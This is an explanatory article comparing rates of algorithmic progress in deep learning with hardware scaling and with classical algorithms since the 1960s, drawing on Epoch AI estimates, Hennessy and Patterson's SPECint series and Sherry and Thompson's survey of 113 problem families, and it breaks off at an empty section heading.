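# Comparing algorithmic progress in deep learning with hardware scaling and with classical algorithms since the 1960s

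## Terms and units for comparing rates of improvement

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the computation needed to reach a given result. A programmer who replaces a slow sorting method with a faster one makes algorithmic progress, and so does a laboratory that learns to train an equally good language model with half the computation. Better chips also make computing cheaper, and there is a small research literature on how the two sources of improvement compare.

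The comparison usually covers three rates of improvement. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to get the same result from neural networks, the type of program behind current AI systems, halves about every eight months. Hardware follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sorting algorithms have hardly improved in decades, because the best ones already come within a constant factor of a proven minimum.

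These rates measure improvement in different quantities. The hardware figure covers how many calculations a chip performs, or a dollar buys, regardless of the task. The neural-network figure covers how good a result developers get from a given number of calculations, and it is estimated from a statistical fit to a couple of hundred models. The sorting figure is derived mathematically and covers the number of steps needed to reach an exact answer as the list gets longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses hardware price-performance as FLOP per dollar (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and algorithmic efficiency as performance per FLOP.

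Hernandez and Brown point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply because their units differ. If a chip performs twice as many operations per dollar and a method needs half as many operations, the cost falls to a quarter. A measurement in dollars therefore combines both gains. Hernandez and Brown counted a tenfold fall in the operations needed to reach one level of accuracy in image recognition over four years. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same level from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in a shorter time. Newer chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip all contribute to such dollar figures.

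### Steps and input size

An algorithm is a definite set of instructions for turning an input into an output. One algorithm for sorting a hand of cards is to compare neighbouring cards, swap any pair that is out of order, and repeat until no pair needs swapping. The input size, n, is the amount of data the algorithm works on. For a list of 1,000 file names, n is 1,000.

Asymptotic complexity is how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the input size n, ignoring constant factors and minor terms. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), a survey of 113 classical problems, gives the example of a method that alphabetizes n file names in 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 names. Computer scientists drop the one half and the lone n and write O(n²). This is off by a factor of about two, but it still shows that for long lists, ten times as many names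 take about a hundred times as many steps. Merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results, has complexity O(n log n), so going from 1,000 names to 10,000 multiplies its work by only about 13.

Sherry and Thompson group all algorithms that solve the same stated problem into an algorithm family. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, both belong to the comparison sorting family. The gain from one algorithm to another in the same family is the old algorithm's number of steps divided by the new one's at the same problem size n.

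### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a number called a weight. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers it learns from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these numbers in response to mistakes. Given a photograph of a cat, an untrained network might put the probability of "cat" at 10%. Training then shifts the weights slightly to raise that probability and moves on to the next photograph.

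A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.1 × 0.02. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that developers spend on training a model. For language models a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶. A count of FLOP leaves out some real improvements: FlashAttention, a way of organising one part of the calculation, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

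Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in twenty every time has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0; at one in ten, the loss is 2.3. Loss is also called log-perplexity in some papers.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models, data or training compute grow. Ho and colleagues start from a widely used one:

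L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is a floor that no amount of training removes, because text can't be predicted perfectly, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted a simpler law to small models, with training compute as the only variable and an exponent of 0.093. Under that law, a tenfold rise in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such relationships have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are empirical and may fail beyond the observed range.

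Neural networks have no practical counterpart to O(n log n). Hernandez and Brown attribute this to the answers being approximate and to the lack of a clear measure of how difficult a problem such as recognising photographs is. Test scores are also a poor measure of progress, because equal gains can remove very different shares of the errors. A rise in accuracy from 89% to 94% removes almost half the errors, while a rise of the same five points from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all of them. Hernandez and Brown therefore hold the score fixed and count the FLOP needed to reach it.

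For any two training methods, the compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is four. Most estimates treat this factor as the same for small and large training runs, but Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP matches the old method with C. The word "algorithmic" is probably something of a misnomer, according to an essay in *Gradient Updates*, an opinion newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI. The usual estimates for language models compare whole models, so they also count gains from better training text as algorithmic progress.

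### From halving times to yearly rates

Papers on neural networks tend to give halving times, while Sherry and Thompson give percentages per year. Both can be converted to an annual factor, which is the factor by which the computation needed for a result falls in one year. If the computation halves every h months, the annual factor is 2^(12/h), so a halving time of eight months gives 2^(12/8), or about 2.83. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the annual factor. A gain of 15% a year is an annual factor of 1.15, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.140, or about five years.

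| Halving or doubling time | Annual factor | Gain per year | Factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.83 | 183% | about 33,000 |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 68% | about 180 |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 41% | 32 |
| about 5 years | 1.15 | 15% | about 4 |

The 16-month row matches Hernandez and Brown's estimate for image recognition, and the last row matches Sherry and Thompson's figure for the median algorithm family on problems of a million items.

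A gain of 15% a year means 15% more results from the same computation, or 13% less computation for each result. The two percentages are close at low rates, but a halving time of eight months means a gain of 183% a year and a reduction of 65%. Compounding also magnifies uncertainty. Ho and colleagues give their halving time a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to an improvement by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 over one year, and between about 380 and 17 million over ten.

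### Four choices behind every rate

Measuring a rate of algorithmic progress requires choosing which result to hold fixed, what problem size to compare at, which algorithm to start from, and which years to cover. Published figures often leave these choices implicit, though each can change the measured rate by a lot.

Sorting algorithms are easy to compare on a fixed result because a list is either in order or not. A neural network's performance varies by degree, so researchers have to choose a threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argue that a low threshold tends to understate progress. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Anson Ho uses their data to show that the halving time can differ tenfold between thresholds. Hernandez and Brown had worried about the same problem but found halving times of 16 and 17 months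 at the two accuracy levels they tried, so the sensitivity may be uneven. The apparent rate of progress also depends on the measure. Ho observes that log-perplexity has fallen fairly steadily, whereas the length of text a model can take in at once grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply.

Problem size can change whether hardware or algorithms improved more. In a hypothetical ten-year period, chips become 32 times faster by doubling in speed every two years. Over the same period, a single discovery replaces a sorting method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n.

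| Items in the list | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Gain from the algorithm | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 | 384 | 11 times | 35 months |
| 256 | 65,536 | 2,048 | 32 times | 24 months |
| 1,024 | about 1 million | 10,240 | 102 times | 18 months |
| 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 21 million | 52,000 times | 8 months |

A shop sorting 64 receipts gained more from the chips, one sorting 256 gained equally from both, and one sorting 1,024 gained more from the algorithm. With a million items, the gain from this one change in sorting method matches the pace that Ho and colleagues estimate for language models. If each step of the new method took four times as long, the two gains would be equal at roughly 1,300 items, but the chips would still help more with shorter lists and the algorithm with longer ones.

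For neural networks, the closest equivalent to problem size is training compute, and whether algorithms or hardware improved faster may depend on it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 gave a gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of training compute. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would bring. They extrapolated the larger figure from small experiments, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction.

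The measured rate of improvement also depends on the starting algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern language models of one design, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. It improves by 0% a year when measured against a plain transformer, the design that displaced the LSTM, because its advantage stays at a constant factor of two. The rates differ because the transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute. In classical computer science, the starting point is often a brute-force method, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. Ho notes that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results may not equal the compute that 2024 methods save on 2020 results. The two agree only if the newer methods have the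 same advantage at every scale.

Measured rates also depend on the years covered. Sherry and Thompson observe that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps. Suppose the sorting discovery in the invented example came at the end of year three. For a list of a million items, the measured gain would average 37-fold a year over the first three years, with no gain over the remaining seven. Trends in AI are smoother, but their slopes also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of what AI systems can do and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. These capability measures do not convert into halving times, but a straight line fitted to any accelerating series is flatter the earlier it starts.

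## How fast hardware has improved since the 1960s

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and chips do logic and arithmetic by combining many of them. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years, the version people now call Moore's law. Doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by 32 over ten years, compared with about 1,000 for doubling every year.

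The prediction that transistor counts would double every two years held for about 50 years but no longer does, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture. The textbook's 2010 edition described a new Intel processor with 1.17 billion transistors. At that rate, the count would have reached about 106 billion by 2022, but Apple's M2 processor of that year had 20 billion. The size of the shortfall depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip also released in 2022, has about 80 billion transistors on a much larger piece of silicon.

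More transistors do not by themselves make a program run faster. For about three decades the extra speed came from a second regularity, Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, observed that smaller transistors could run faster while the power used per area of silicon stayed the same. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former length and lowers the voltage in the same proportion. Each transistor then takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The power that a switching transistor draws is proportional to

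C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values and the frequency rises to 1.4, so the power falls to about half. Half the power in half the area means that the chip runs no hotter than before.

Hennessy and Patterson date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, when manufacturers could no longer lower current and voltage and still make dependable circuits. If voltage stays constant, shrinking transistors and raising their frequency as before leaves the power of each transistor unchanged. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chip makers therefore stopped relying on higher clock speeds (the number of switching cycles per second) and put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores only help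 with work that programmers can divide up. If a program has to do 10% of its work in sequence, extra cores can never make it run more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

### The SPECint series

Computer architects prefer to measure speed by timing real programs, because transistor counts and clock speeds are poor guides to it. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which grew out of efforts in the late 1980s to improve on misleading speed tests, publishes sets of programs for this purpose. One set, SPECint, works mainly with whole numbers. Its 2017 version has ten programs, including a C compiler, a video compressor, a route planner, a computer network simulator, and programs that play chess and Go.

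For each program, the tester divides the running time on a reference machine by the running time on the new machine. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so doubling the speed of one program raises the score by the same percentage whichever program it is. For the standard "base" results, the tester must compile all programs in the same language with the same settings, which makes it harder for vendors to tune their machines to the test.

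SPEC has issued six versions since 1989, and scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Hennessy and Patterson link the scores using computers tested on two successive versions. If such a computer scored 40 on the old version and 8 on the new one, they would multiply other new scores by five to put them on the old scale. Repeating this for each new version gives every processor a speed relative to the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s.

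| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | Better manufacturing |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Better manufacturing and new processor designs |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Limits on power and on overlapping instructions |
| 2011–2015 | just under 12% | about 6 years | Limits on dividing work among cores |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years | Slowing of Moore's law |

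The series does not reach back to the 1960s, but Hennessy and Patterson also put performance growth over the first 25 years of electronic computers at about 25% a year. They attribute part of the fast growth after 1986 to design ideas, such as simpler instructions, running several instructions at once, and keeping recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. They estimate that better manufacturing alone would have given about 35% a year, and that processors in 2003 were 7.5 times as fast as that rate would have made them. A good deal of the measured hardware progress therefore came from ingenuity similar to that used in algorithm design.

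Performance rose about 90,000-fold over the whole series. Sherry and Thompson compare classical algorithms with the part from 1978 to 2017, when the rates in the table imply average growth of a little over 30% a year. Processors since 2015 have improved at less than a third of that pace. An algorithm family can therefore improve more slowly than the long-run hardware average but faster than recent processors.

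The slowdown in the series seems well supported, but the speed of the growth before it is less certain. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a blog analysis, fits a separate trend to the results for each SPECint version. It gives growth of 26% a year for the 1992 version, about half of Hennessy and Patterson's rate for those years, and 10.5% for the 2017 version, close to their 9%. Hennessy and Patterson follow the fastest machines, whereas a fitted trend also reflects slower ones, which may explain much of the gap. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also found growth above 50% a year until about 2004, followed by a slowdown.

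Joining versions could also build up errors, since few programs are kept from one version to the next. *How Many VAXes Fit In The Palms Of Your Hands* describes a more direct check, which ran the original 1989 programs on one core of a 2021 server. The server was an estimated 17,826 times as fast as the VAX, while the joined series gives roughly 70,000 to 90,000 for the best processors of about that time. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because the 1989 score includes programs heavy in decimal arithmetic, and the top scores in the joined series use several cores. The gap is also smaller in terms of annual growth, since over 43 years a factor of 17,826 is about 26% a year and a factor of 88,000 is about 30%.

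SPECint scores also include some software progress, because a better compiler turns the same program into faster instructions. Since 2007 the highest scores have come from compilers that automatically spread work over several cores, which makes single-core speed hard to judge. Hennessy and Patterson themselves doubt that the programs represent modern computing very well. About a third are at least partly in Fortran, a language from the 1950s, and none resembles a phone app that translates a sign through the camera.

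### Graphics processors and AI accelerators

Developers train neural networks mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and on accelerators designed for AI, such as Google's TPUs. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. This work divides easily among thousands of small processing units, so the end of Dennard scaling slowed progress in these chips less than in general-purpose processors.

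Epoch AI collected the specifications of 47 chips that researchers used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Growth differed a lot by measure:

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 4.1 years | 18% |
| Calculations per second per watt | 3.0 years | 26% |
| Transistors per chip | 2.9 years | 27% |
| Calculations per second | 2.3 years | 35% |
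| Calculations per dollar | 2.1 years | 39% |

The calculations here use 32-bit numbers, which were the usual format for many years. Speed grew faster than the number of transistors because designers also changed how the transistors worked together. Clock speed contributed little, since it rose only about fourfold in more than 15 years, or less than 10% a year.

Energy efficiency and price-performance don't always improve at the same rate as speed. A chip that runs twice as fast but uses 1.5 times the power is only a third more efficient. Price-performance can improve even when speed doesn't change. Hennessy and Patterson note that an $800 phone now performs as well as the world's fastest computer of 2000, which cost more than $100 million. The price of that performance has fallen by a factor of more than 125,000.

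More recent estimates for AI chips are a little higher. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* estimates that speed per chip grows 36% a year for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the energy efficiency of leading chips grows 40% a year when they use 16-bit numbers and special matrix units.

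Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate is adjusted for inflation and covers 24 kinds of chip, weighted by sales. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar, or again about 49% a year over nine years.

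These prices cover only the chips, not servers or electricity. Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies paid their manufacturers, because the companies did not sell the chips to outsiders in those years. This makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

### Shorter numbers and matrix units

Much of the improvement in AI chips has come from using numbers with fewer digits, which works because neural networks tolerate rounding. Circuits for shorter numbers are much smaller, so several fit in the space of one larger circuit. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the area of a circuit that multiplies 32-bit numbers as 7,700 square micrometres, compared with 1,640 for 16-bit numbers and 282 for 8-bit whole numbers.

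Matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, reduce the energy spent on overhead. Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 picojoules per instruction, 20 times the 1.5 picojoules used by a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. One matrix instruction does many multiplications and additions, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic.

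The speed of a single Nvidia chip at running trained neural networks rose about 5,000-fold in the 12 years from the K20X to the B200, according to *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024).

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Matrix instructions and similar | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing process | 3 |
| Skipping zeros in the network's weights | 2 |
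| Larger area of silicon | 2 |
| Product | 4,800 |

By the manufacturer's own figures, which compare each chip at its most favourable number format, the full gain amounts to a doubling every year. Better manufacturing accounts for only about 10% a year, close to the recent rate for general-purpose processors. The larger area is arguably more hardware rather than better hardware, because the B200 joins two pieces of silicon, each as large as manufacturers can make. Without the gains from shorter numbers, skipped zeros and larger area, the improvement is a factor of 37.5, or about 35% a year.

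Published rates of improvement for the same chips can differ so much because they treat the length of numbers differently. Epoch AI's 49% figure for performance per dollar is based on the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. If a chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, that measure stays the same, while Dally's count doubles. In practice the benefit lies somewhere between the two, since developers can use shorter numbers only where a model's accuracy does not suffer. Epoch AI found that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to matrix units with 16-bit numbers made the same chip about eight times as fast on average, which is as much as seven years of progress in 32-bit speed.

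The speedup from using shorter numbers depends on both hardware and algorithms. Chips had to support the shorter formats, and researchers had to learn how to train networks with less precise arithmetic. A FLOP count treats an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, so estimates of algorithmic progress that count FLOP leave out this gain, and it appears as faster hardware instead.

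Nearly all of these figures are peak speeds from specification sheets. Training runs typically reach 20% to 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI, so peak speed is a somewhat better guide for AI chips than the National Academies report suggests when it calls the peak rate "a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". But memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so processing units may increasingly have to wait for data. Peak figures also leave out the gains in real speed that software can bring after a chip goes on sale. Dally reported that better software made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at standard training tasks within two and a half years.

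### Better hardware and more hardware

Training compute has grown much faster than any of these measures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. For AI models in general, Epoch AI estimates 4.4-fold growth a year since 2010. Training compute grew faster than chips improved because developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer.

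Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 among faster chips, more chips and longer training runs. The last two columns below show its median estimates applied to a hypothetical training run.

| Component | Annual factor | Share of growth | First year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | about 27% | 100 units | 141 units |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | about 40% | 10,000 | 16,900 |
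| Length of the run | 1.53 | about 33% | 60 days | 92 days |
| Training compute | 3.65 | 100% | 60 million unit-days | 219 million unit-days |

Only about a quarter of the growth comes from better chips. Each share is a ratio of logarithms, because the factors multiply. Their product, 3.65, is lower than the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more components. For models with all the data, the product grew 4.3-fold a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct estimate. The split also depends somewhat on the starting year. With data from 2017 onwards, the factor for chip speed rises from 1.4 to 1.6. Developers may also have used a growing share of each chip's peak speed, perhaps 1.1 times as much each year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left this out.

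Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute each year, close to the separate estimate of 1.49 based on chip prices. By this calculation, higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in training compute. The two figures agree only approximately because they cover different years and chips are only part of the cost of training.

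Factors other than chip technology can also limit this kind of growth. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, yearly growth would fall from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold. Leading developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster, but this would require a rising share of the supply. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

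Whether hardware scaling is faster than algorithmic progress therefore depends on what "hardware scaling" means. The table below compares the main measures of hardware scaling with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress in language models.

| Rate | Annual factor | Doubling or halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of general-purpose processors since 2015 | 1.09 | 8 years |
| Speed of one AI chip, 16-bit numbers | 1.36 | 2.3 years |
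| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.40 | 2 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months |
| **Algorithmic progress in language models** | **2.83** | **8 months** |
| Spending on training leading models | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Training compute of leading models | 5 | 5.2 months |

Ho and colleagues' confidence interval runs from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Even the low end exceeds every rate of hardware improvement in the table, so it seems fairly safe to say that neural-network methods improve faster than chips, at least if the estimate applies at this scale. The comparison with growth in the quantity of hardware is less certain. Training compute has grown faster than the central estimate, but the top of the interval is slightly above fivefold a year.

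The relevant rate also depends on who is training the model. A university group with a fixed budget gets about 1.5 times as much computation each year from better chips. It would gain more than that from better methods if Ho and colleagues' rate holds for small models. A leading developer whose spending grows 3.5-fold each year gets five times as much computation each year, which is probably more than it gains from better methods.

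## A survey of 113 classical problems

### Choosing the problems

In 2010 a council of advisers to the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from a single type of program, linear solvers. To test whether the claim holds for algorithms in general, Sherry and Thompson needed a sample that wasn't selected for success.

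The survey covers the 11 subfields that overlapped most in the course lists of 20 leading computer science departments: combinatorics, statistics and machine learning, cryptography, numerical analysis, databases, operating systems, computer networks, robotics, signal processing, computer graphics and bioinformatics. For each subfield, it draws on one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. Some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades, so the total is 57 books instead of 66.

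The list of problems came from the chapters, subheadings and indexes of these books. A problem stayed on the list only if at least one research paper dealt with it, which removed classroom puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Sherry and Thompson then traced the history of each problem through more than 1,137 papers. They ended up with 113 algorithm families of about eight algorithms each.

The survey covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer to a precisely stated problem. An algorithm counts as an improvement if it lowers the family's asymptotic complexity on the least favourable input (the worst case). Few algorithms do so, and the average family has 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

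Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, lists all the families, which range from sorting and multiplication to giving change in coins and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Building, searching, adding to and deleting from a self-balancing tree (a structure that keeps data in order) count as four families, while matrix multiplication counts as one. Each family has equal weight in the results, regardless of how much computer time the world spends on it. The percentages therefore describe textbook problems, and weighting them by use could change them considerably.

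### The yearly rate and a worked example

Sherry and Thompson convert the gain between two algorithms (old steps divided by new steps at size n) into a yearly rate over t years:

rate = gain^(1/t) − 1.

One of the survey's examples is the maximum-subarray problem, which has uses in genetics. The task is to find the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the highest total. If a shop's daily profits and losses are 3, −5, 4, −1, 6 and −2, the best run is 4, −1, 6, which totals 9.

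The brute-force method tries every possible first and last day and adds up the numbers in between, which takes about n³ steps. Ulf Grenander, who posed the problem in 1977, reduced this to n² steps. One way is to keep a running total, so that extending a run by a day takes one addition. Michael Shamos then found a method that takes n log n steps. It splits the list in half and uses the fact that the best run lies in the left half, in the right half or across the middle.

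Joseph Kadane's method needs only one pass through the list, or about n steps. For each day, it finds the best total of any run ending that day, which is the larger of that day's number alone and that day's number plus the previous day's best total. For the shop, these totals are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9 and 7, so the answer is 9.

For a list of a million numbers, brute force takes about 10¹⁸ steps and Kadane's method about 10⁶, a speedup by a factor of 10¹². A computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 32 years for brute force and a thousandth of a second for Kadane's method.

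Sherry and Thompson date Kadane's method to 1982, five years after the brute-force version. With t = 5, the annual factor is 10^(12/5), or 251, a rate of about 25,000% a year. The family has not improved since, because any method has to read all n numbers. If t runs to 2019, when the survey's data end, it is 42 years and the annual factor is 10^(12/42), or 1.93, a rate of 93% a year.

| Numbers in the list | Gain, n³ to n | Annual factor, 1977–1982 | Annual factor, 1977–2019 | Annual factor, 1977–2019, starting from n² |
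|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 16 | 1.39 | 1.18 |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 251 | 1.93 | 1.39 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 3,981 | 2.68 | 1.64 |

All these rates are calculated from the same few discoveries. Over the longer period, with a list of 1,000 numbers, the family improved faster than the long-run growth in processor speed of a little over 30% a year if the count starts from brute force, but more slowly if it starts from Grenander's n² method.

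Sherry and Thompson do not say when t ends. They ignore years before 1940 so that problems known since ancient Greece do not get rates near zero, and they describe the remaining years as those in which an algorithm was "eligible for improvement", which suggests the longer period. Later work from the same MIT group uses different conventions. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, define t as the number of years since the problem's first algorithm. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, measure from the first algorithm to the current best one. Rome's earlier thesis, *The Space Race* (2023), averages the yearly rate over the separate improvements. If the two middle steps of the maximum-subarray problem came in 1978 and 1979, this convention would give an average annual factor of about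 350,000.

Using the longer period avoids relying on the exact date of the last discovery, which can be uncertain. *Linear Time Computation of the Maximal Linear and Circular Sums* (2013) dates Kadane's method to around 1977, and Kadane's own account, *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Sub-Array Problem* (2023), begins in the late 1970s. Moving the discovery from 1982 to 1979 would raise the short-period factor from 251 to a million but leave the figure of 1.93 unchanged.

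### Results at three problem sizes

Sherry and Thompson calculated rates for 110 of the 113 families. They left out the other three because the formulas for the early and late algorithms were too different to compare. The hardware rate is the long-run SPECint average.

| | n = 1,000 | n = 1 million | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement of the median family, per year | 6% | 15% | 28% |
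| Families that improved faster than hardware | 18% | 30% | 43% |

The median family overtakes hardware only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion. A list of that many 64-bit numbers takes up 8.5 terabytes, more than most personal computers can store.

The median rates are about what a single algorithmic improvement would produce. If a family's best algorithm went once from n² to n log n steps, and the gain were spread over the 79 years from 1940 to 2019, the family would improve by 6%, 15% and 25% a year at the three problem sizes.

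As with sorting, gains rise with problem size. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the gain grows from 15-fold with 100 items to about 4 million-fold with 100 million. This is roughly the gain from reducing the number of steps from n to log n.

The median does not show that the families include two large clusters. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of the fast-improving families went from exponential to polynomial complexity, for example from 2ⁿ steps to n³. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, MIT's announcement of the study, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. A lock with one ten-digit dial has 10 combinations and a lock with four has 10,000, but a lock with 50 has 10⁵⁰, too many for any computer to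 try.

Matrix chain multiplication is one of the families in the fast cluster. The task is to find which order of multiplying a series of matrices takes the least arithmetic. Liu gives the example of three matrices with 6 × 5, 5 × 8 and 8 × 4 entries. Starting with the first two takes 432 multiplications in total, while starting with the last two takes 280. With 20 matrices there are about 1.8 billion possible orders, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole showed how to find the best order in about n³ steps, or 8,000 for 20 matrices, by solving short stretches of the chain first and reusing the answers. T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced this to n log n in the early 1980s.

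The overall results seem to depend little on how the problems are grouped. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, divided the material into 128 families and measured matrices by side length instead of the number of entries. The three median rates were the same. The shares that beat hardware were 17%, 30% and 45%, and the crossing point was 1.23 trillion.

Short summaries of the survey tend to omit the exact problem size. Gordon reports that 43% of families matched or beat Moore's law on "large computing problems", which is the result for a billion items. Sherry and Thompson themselves give a range of 30% to 43% for "moderate-sized problems", which leaves out the 18% they found at a thousand items.

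### Fewer improvements since the 1970s

Research on these problems peaked in the 1970s. In that decade computer scientists published the first algorithms for 23 families and improved the algorithms for 34% of the families already known. Liu, who studied a slightly revised list, found improvements for 33% of known families in the 1970s and only 7% in the 2010s.

Sherry and Thompson suggest several possible reasons. Some algorithms may already be as good as possible, the easier discoveries may be used up, and researchers may have moved on to approximate methods. Liu found that 64% of the families had already reached a theoretical minimum, which is good evidence for the first reason, though some of the proofs rest on unproven conjectures. There is also some evidence that researchers' attention shifted. *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* (Tontici, 2024) reports that since the 1980s, more problems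 have had improvements in parallel algorithms, which divide the work among several processors, than in sequential ones. Li and colleagues find that work on approximate algorithms is still growing.

Improvements were rare for any one problem, even averaged over the whole period. Sherry and Thompson estimate that between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm family with n³ complexity had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², and one with n² complexity had a 0.5% chance per year of moving to n. At the first rate, the average wait would be about 65 years.

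The decline complicates comparisons with recent hardware. The median family's improvement of 15% a year at a million items exceeds the recent 9% a year for general-purpose processors, but it is an average over decades that include the 1970s. In the 2010s, more than nine in ten families did not improve at all by this measure, so processors still improved faster than the typical algorithm, despite their slow progress.

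### Choices that raise or lower the measured rates

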